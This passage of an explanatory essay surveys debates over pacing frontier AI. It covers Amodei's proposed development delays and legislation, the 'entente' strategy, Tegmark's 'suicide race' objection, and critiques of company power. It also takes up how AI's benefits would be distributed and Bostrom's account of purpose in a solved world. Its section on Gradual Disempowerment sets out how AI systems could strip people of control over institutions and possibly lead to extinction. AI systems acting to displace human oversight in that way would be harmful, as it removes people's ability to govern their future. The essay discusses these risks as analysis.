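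Around seven million people die in six weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay would cause that many deaths only if superintelligence could have saved all of those people and if the delay made it, and every treatment that follows, arrive six weeks later. Other companies did not stop. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If Google or another rival reaches superintelligence first, Anthropic's delay may cause almost no deaths, but it also does little to make that rival's system safe. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

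Amodei's proposals for legislation go further. He wants companies to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, and a regulator that can block the release of a dangerous model. He also proposes a speed limit on AI that helps to build its successors. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic already waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

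This waiting period resembles the pause that Bostrom favours, because researchers could use it to study a finished system. At the fastest rate of safety progress in Bostrom's example, 14 days would lower a 50% risk to about 48%, while 60 to 90 days would lower it to between 37% and 41%. Those rates are guesses about AGI, so the example shows only why the length of the wait might matter.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. UA.News points out that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing less than two weeks earlier. A delay to a company's next product is some evidence that its leaders mean what they say, though strict rules could also protect a rich company from smaller rivals.

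Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made that objection. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that only companies with large legal teams could afford to comply, and that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Zvi, the blogger who had criticised Amodei's January essay, thinks instead that the plan asks too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will push its rivals to adopt higher standards, but Zvi considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and objects that the company's progress also encourages those rivals to race.

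## Who would decide, who would gain, and what would be left for people to do?

Even if the extra time Amodei asks for is enough for developers to build powerful AI that works well and stays under people's control, somebody still has to decide what it does and who benefits. If AI also does most of the work, people could lose much of their influence over companies and governments, and they would have to find other things to do.

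### Should democracies try to get there first?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes that democracies should set the terms, using a strategy he calls an "entente". A coalition of democratic countries would develop AI quickly, protect its supply of chips, and keep rivals from getting advanced chips or the machines that make them. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and to offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. Amodei hopes that as more countries joined, the remaining rivals would find it better to accept the same offer than to compete with a stronger opponent.

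His main reason is fear of what dictators could do with AI. Today they depend on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to carry out the worst orders. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that AI would remove that limit, and that a system able to read everyone's messages could find opponents before they organised. A balance of power between countries would not protect the citizens of a dictatorship, because they would have no powerful AI of their own.

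Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that an arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, whereas the race for AGI is a "suicide race" that both sides lose if either finishes. In his view, researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He argues that if the West speeds up, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

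Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He says any company that claims to have a secret one is lying, because even a company that lost the race would want the winner to keep control, and so would share its plan. The argument is good but not conclusive, because a reliable method of control would also make a company's products easier to sell, which is a reason to keep it secret.

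Tegmark proposes that each country set safety standards for AI, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell any tool AI that met them. Anyone who wanted to build AGI would first have to show, with numbers, that it was safe enough. (He puts the failure rate of approved jet engines at less than one in a million per hour.) He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow. Like Aguirre's similar argument, this one works only if both governments believe they would lose control of AGI.

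A reader of Tegmark's post suggested that the underlying disagreement is over whether losing control of AI or permanent dictatorship is the greater danger. Suppose, for illustration, that racing raises the chance of losing control by 20 percentage points and lowers the chance of permanent dictatorship by 30. Racing would then make sense to someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, but not to someone who thinks losing control is twice as bad. Tegmark would reject these numbers, since he thinks a race makes losing control overwhelmingly likely.

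Amodei's 2026 version of the plan partly meets the objection. He still wants to deny China chips, but now says democracies could use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. He expects chip controls to work for at most a few years, after which China will make its own chips. Tegmark is willing to wait a couple of decades. If it takes that long to work out how to control AI, the lead will end before the work is done.

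Citizens of countries outside the coalition would also have no vote on its terms, and those inside it would have to trust their own governments. Amodei ranks democratic governments second among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. He wants laws against using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and he worries about drone armies that a few people could operate without anyone else's cooperation.

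### Companies that define the problem and the remedy

Amodei's case for taking the lead depends on his claim that others will build powerful AI anyway. Tegmark later described a camp that calls superintelligence inevitable and concludes that its own side should build it. Other critics dispute the claim of inevitability and ask who benefits when the public believes it.

In "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, and further back to eugenics. TESCREAL is an acronym for the seven movements. Gebru and Torres argue that people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction share most of their beliefs, and that both tend to conclude that a group like their own should build AGI.

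The history of an idea doesn't show whether it is wrong, but Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument. Before engineers can test a product, they have to state what it is for and in what conditions it should work. Nobody can do that for a system that is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres recommend building AI for well-defined tasks. Their argument is close to the case for tool AI, although they have little sympathy for most of the people who make that case.

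In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues that company leaders warn of a catastrophe and then present themselves as the people responsible enough to prevent it, much like the indispensability that Barkett describes. When they say nobody can stop progress, he thinks they mean "you can't stop us". Meanwhile, he argues, governments pay less attention to existing harms, such as software that times warehouse workers' movements and fires those who are slow. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that talk of imminent AGI makes the companies' present course look inevitable.

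O'Sullivan's best example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. This is good evidence that a board set up to restrain a company could not do so, but much weaker evidence about whether the company's warnings are sincere.

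Many people who give the same warnings have nothing to sell. Tegmark does not run an AI company, and he fears losing control at least as much as Amodei does. Tegmark would welcome some of O'Sullivan's remedies, such as proof of safety before release and international limits on the most dangerous research. O'Sullivan's other remedies would give ordinary people a say whether or not AGI is near. For instance, citizens' assemblies could block a city's use of facial recognition, and the public could own some of the computing power.

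The optimists answer that an assembly in one city cannot stop a company in another country, whereas powerful states can set terms for everyone. But Amodei's trust in chip controls is in tension with his belief that nobody can stop the technology. If governments can hold China back for several years by restricting chips, they could presumably slow their own companies in the same way, and not doing so would be a political choice.

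### Who would get the cures and the money?

Amodei expects about half of the new health benefits to reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. By then, he wants people in developing countries to be at least healthier than people in rich countries are today, even if the rich countries have moved further ahead.

The history of HIV treatment gives a rough test of that timing. Effective drug combinations came into use in rich countries in 1996. At the end of 2003, the World Health Organization estimated that only about 2% of the Africans who needed them were getting them. By then, generic manufacturers had cut the price from more than $10,000 a year to a few hundred, and rich countries were starting to pay. About half of those in need in sub-Saharan Africa were on treatment by 2010, fourteen years after the first effective treatment but only seven years after cheap production and large-scale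 funding became available. Amodei's range is believable if both are in place from the start.

The entente plan could limit who gets the benefits of AI, because it makes them a reward for political support. Amodei leaves open whether medicines would be part of that reward. If they were, a child with malaria might go without a cure because her government had sided with China. If they weren't, the coalition would have less to offer in exchange for support.

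He also worries that the people least able to make good decisions might reject the new technologies that would help them decide better, and fall further behind until they form a "dystopian underclass". He thinks it would be wrong to force anyone to use these technologies, and hopes that better scientific understanding will persuade people. He points out that most people who complain about modern technology end up using it.

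Some of his proposals, however, leave individuals no way to refuse. He suggests that scientists could eradicate malaria by releasing genetically altered mosquitoes, which would be simpler than treating millions of people. Villagers couldn't opt out of a change to every mosquito in the region the way they can turn down a vaccine. Whole communities would have to agree, and someone would have to decide what counts as agreement. O'Sullivan describes Indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand that have worked out such rules for data, treating it as a shared resource whose use needs collective consent.

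This strengthens Barkett's complaint that the intended beneficiaries had no part in writing the companies' visions. He cites research finding that the public, particularly in poorer countries, cares more than AI developers do about caution, fair distribution and local control. Someone who refuses a treatment may have misunderstood it, as Amodei fears, or may want something else, and a company that treats every refusal as a misunderstanding won't find out which is true.

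Within rich countries, Amodei expects competition to make the new treatments cheap, as it did with mobile phones, and voters to demand access to longer lives. Wealth is harder to spread because most people get theirs by working. He thinks people will keep jobs for a while through *comparative advantage*, which means specialising in whatever they are least bad at compared with AI, but he expects this to fail eventually. If an AI system could do a person's hour of work a thousand times as fast, hiring the person would save 3.6 seconds of computing, and explaining the task would take longer.

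For the long run, Amodei suggests that a universal basic income might be a small part of the answer, or that AI systems might run the economy and distribute resources according to a judgement derived from human values. He says nobody has yet described a good solution. For the transition, he suggests that companies could keep paying employees they no longer need, in addition to the tax he proposed in 2026. He and Anthropic's other founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. That could do a great deal of good, though donors normally choose who receives their money.

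### When institutions stop needing people

A basic income could keep people comfortable without giving them any power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system rebelled.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them simply because institutions need them. American workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped to bring about public education and wider voting rights. They describe how AI could remove it:

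1. Companies replace workers with AI, because those that don't will lose to rivals that do.
2. People earn and spend less, and governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits.
3. Governments automate the police and the army, so fewer people are in a position to refuse an order, and protests become easier to prevent.
4. The companies that gain from this use their wealth to influence laws and culture in favour of more automation.

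Aligning each AI system would not stop the process, because it could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. In the milder version, people stay rich but have little say. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction. They admit that nobody has a convincing plan to prevent it. Amodei shares part of the worry, and writes that democracy ultimately depends on the population being necessary to the economy.

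Their main real-world comparison is with countries that live off oil. A government that can sell oil has less need to tax its citizens, and so less need to listen to them. Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive if they come first. But even oil states need people to run the ministries and protect the rulers, and an AI-run state might not.

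Retired people are another partial counterexample. They no longer work, yet in many democracies they have considerable influence and generous pensions. Law and custom evidently protect some people whom the economy doesn't need. This may be partly because everyone else has parents and expects to grow old, and it is hard to say whether a whole population without work could rely on the same protection.

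*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, replies that human leaders are often selfish and incompetent, so handing some decisions to aligned AI could give people more effective control over what happens to them. It adds that people will be able to watch a gradual problem develop, understand it better than anyone can now, and use AI to help them respond. But it accepts one of the paper's central points, that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, and that AI would remove this constraint.

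The first reply is strongest for people who can choose and dismiss their own AI adviser, and much weaker for people whose government chooses one for them. Climate change counts against the second reply, because people saw it coming for decades and still reacted late. Reacting late matters more here, since the people who need to respond are steadily losing the means to do so. A general strike, for example, would be a serious threat while most of the work still needed people, but a weak one afterwards.

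In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the paper leaves out conflict. He says it describes feedback that makes the problem worse but ignores feedback that would slow it down. People react to a change before it is complete. When depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and may bring it down, even if its accounts are sound. Similarly, people who expect to lose their jobs and influence may organise long before either happens. Jedlička calls a sudden upheaval of this kind a "social singularity".

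This makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, but it isn't entirely reassuring. Jedlička thinks the worst disruption may come from people's reactions to AI before the most advanced systems arrive. He also doesn't show that the protesters would win. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that companies and countries that hold back will lose to those that don't. Resistance would therefore have to spread across borders, which is another coordination problem.

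### What would people do all day?

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a "solved world", where technology can do nearly anything that physics allows and people govern themselves well. He separates two ways in which people could become redundant. In the shallow one, machines take over paid work and people live like contented pensioners. In the deep one, most leisure loses its practical point too. For example, people who run to stay healthy could get the same fitness from a pill. A machine could also choose their clothes better than they can, and perhaps teach and comfort their children better.

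Bostrom thinks a good deal would survive even deep redundancy. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences of art or nature, and do things for their own sake. They could also have two main kinds of purpose.

- **Artificial purposes** are goals that people adopt in order to have something to do. A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole using only her clubs. A robot could put it there more easily, but that wouldn't achieve her goal, which includes doing it herself.
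- **Social and cultural purposes** come from ties to other people. Someone may want to keep a promise, continue a family tradition or honour the dead, and a machine that did it for her would miss the point.

He has compared these quieter purposes to stars, which are always there but which nobody can see until the sun goes down.

Amodei reaches a similar view with less theory. He points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this doesn't seem to bother them much. He enjoys swimming and video games and doesn't mind that others are far better at them. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people who want a sense of achievement could still spend years on a difficult project. Hunter-gatherers might have thought that a life like ours, without hunting, would be meaningless, and they would have been wrong. In 2026 he called finding purpose "a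 matter of attitude", though he accepts that society may handle the change badly.

One objection to both views is that people want to be needed. A nurse's work matters to her partly because a mistake may harm a patient, whereas nobody is worse off if the golfer misses. Banks thought that people hate to feel useless, even in a society as comfortable as the Culture. Amodei's hobbies don't answer this objection, because he enjoys them in his time off from running a company that he believes could affect everyone's future.

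Some evidence supports him on attitude. In a 2014 study of German survey data, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although they weren't working before or after. The main change was that nobody expected them to have a job any more. If some of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet that expectation, a society could remove it by dropping the expectation. But people born into a solved world could not look back on years of useful work, as retired people often can.

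Relationships answer the objection better than chosen challenges do. A girl who wants her father at her school play won't accept a robot in his place, even one with better manners, so he really is needed. This holds only as long as people keep wanting each other, and Amodei gives some reasons to doubt that they will. He reports that many people already find it easier to discuss their problems with AI than with a therapist. He also worries that people could become addicted to AI companions, or let an AI tell them what to do all day and lead good lives without freedom or pride.

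Neither man offers a replacement for work on problems that matter to millions of strangers, such as curing malaria. Bostrom accepts that a solved world would have less of this kind of purpose, but doubts that this is a good reason to keep the problems. People with malaria would presumably agree, and the loss would fall mainly on healthy people who would have liked to help. Nobody knows yet how much they would mind.
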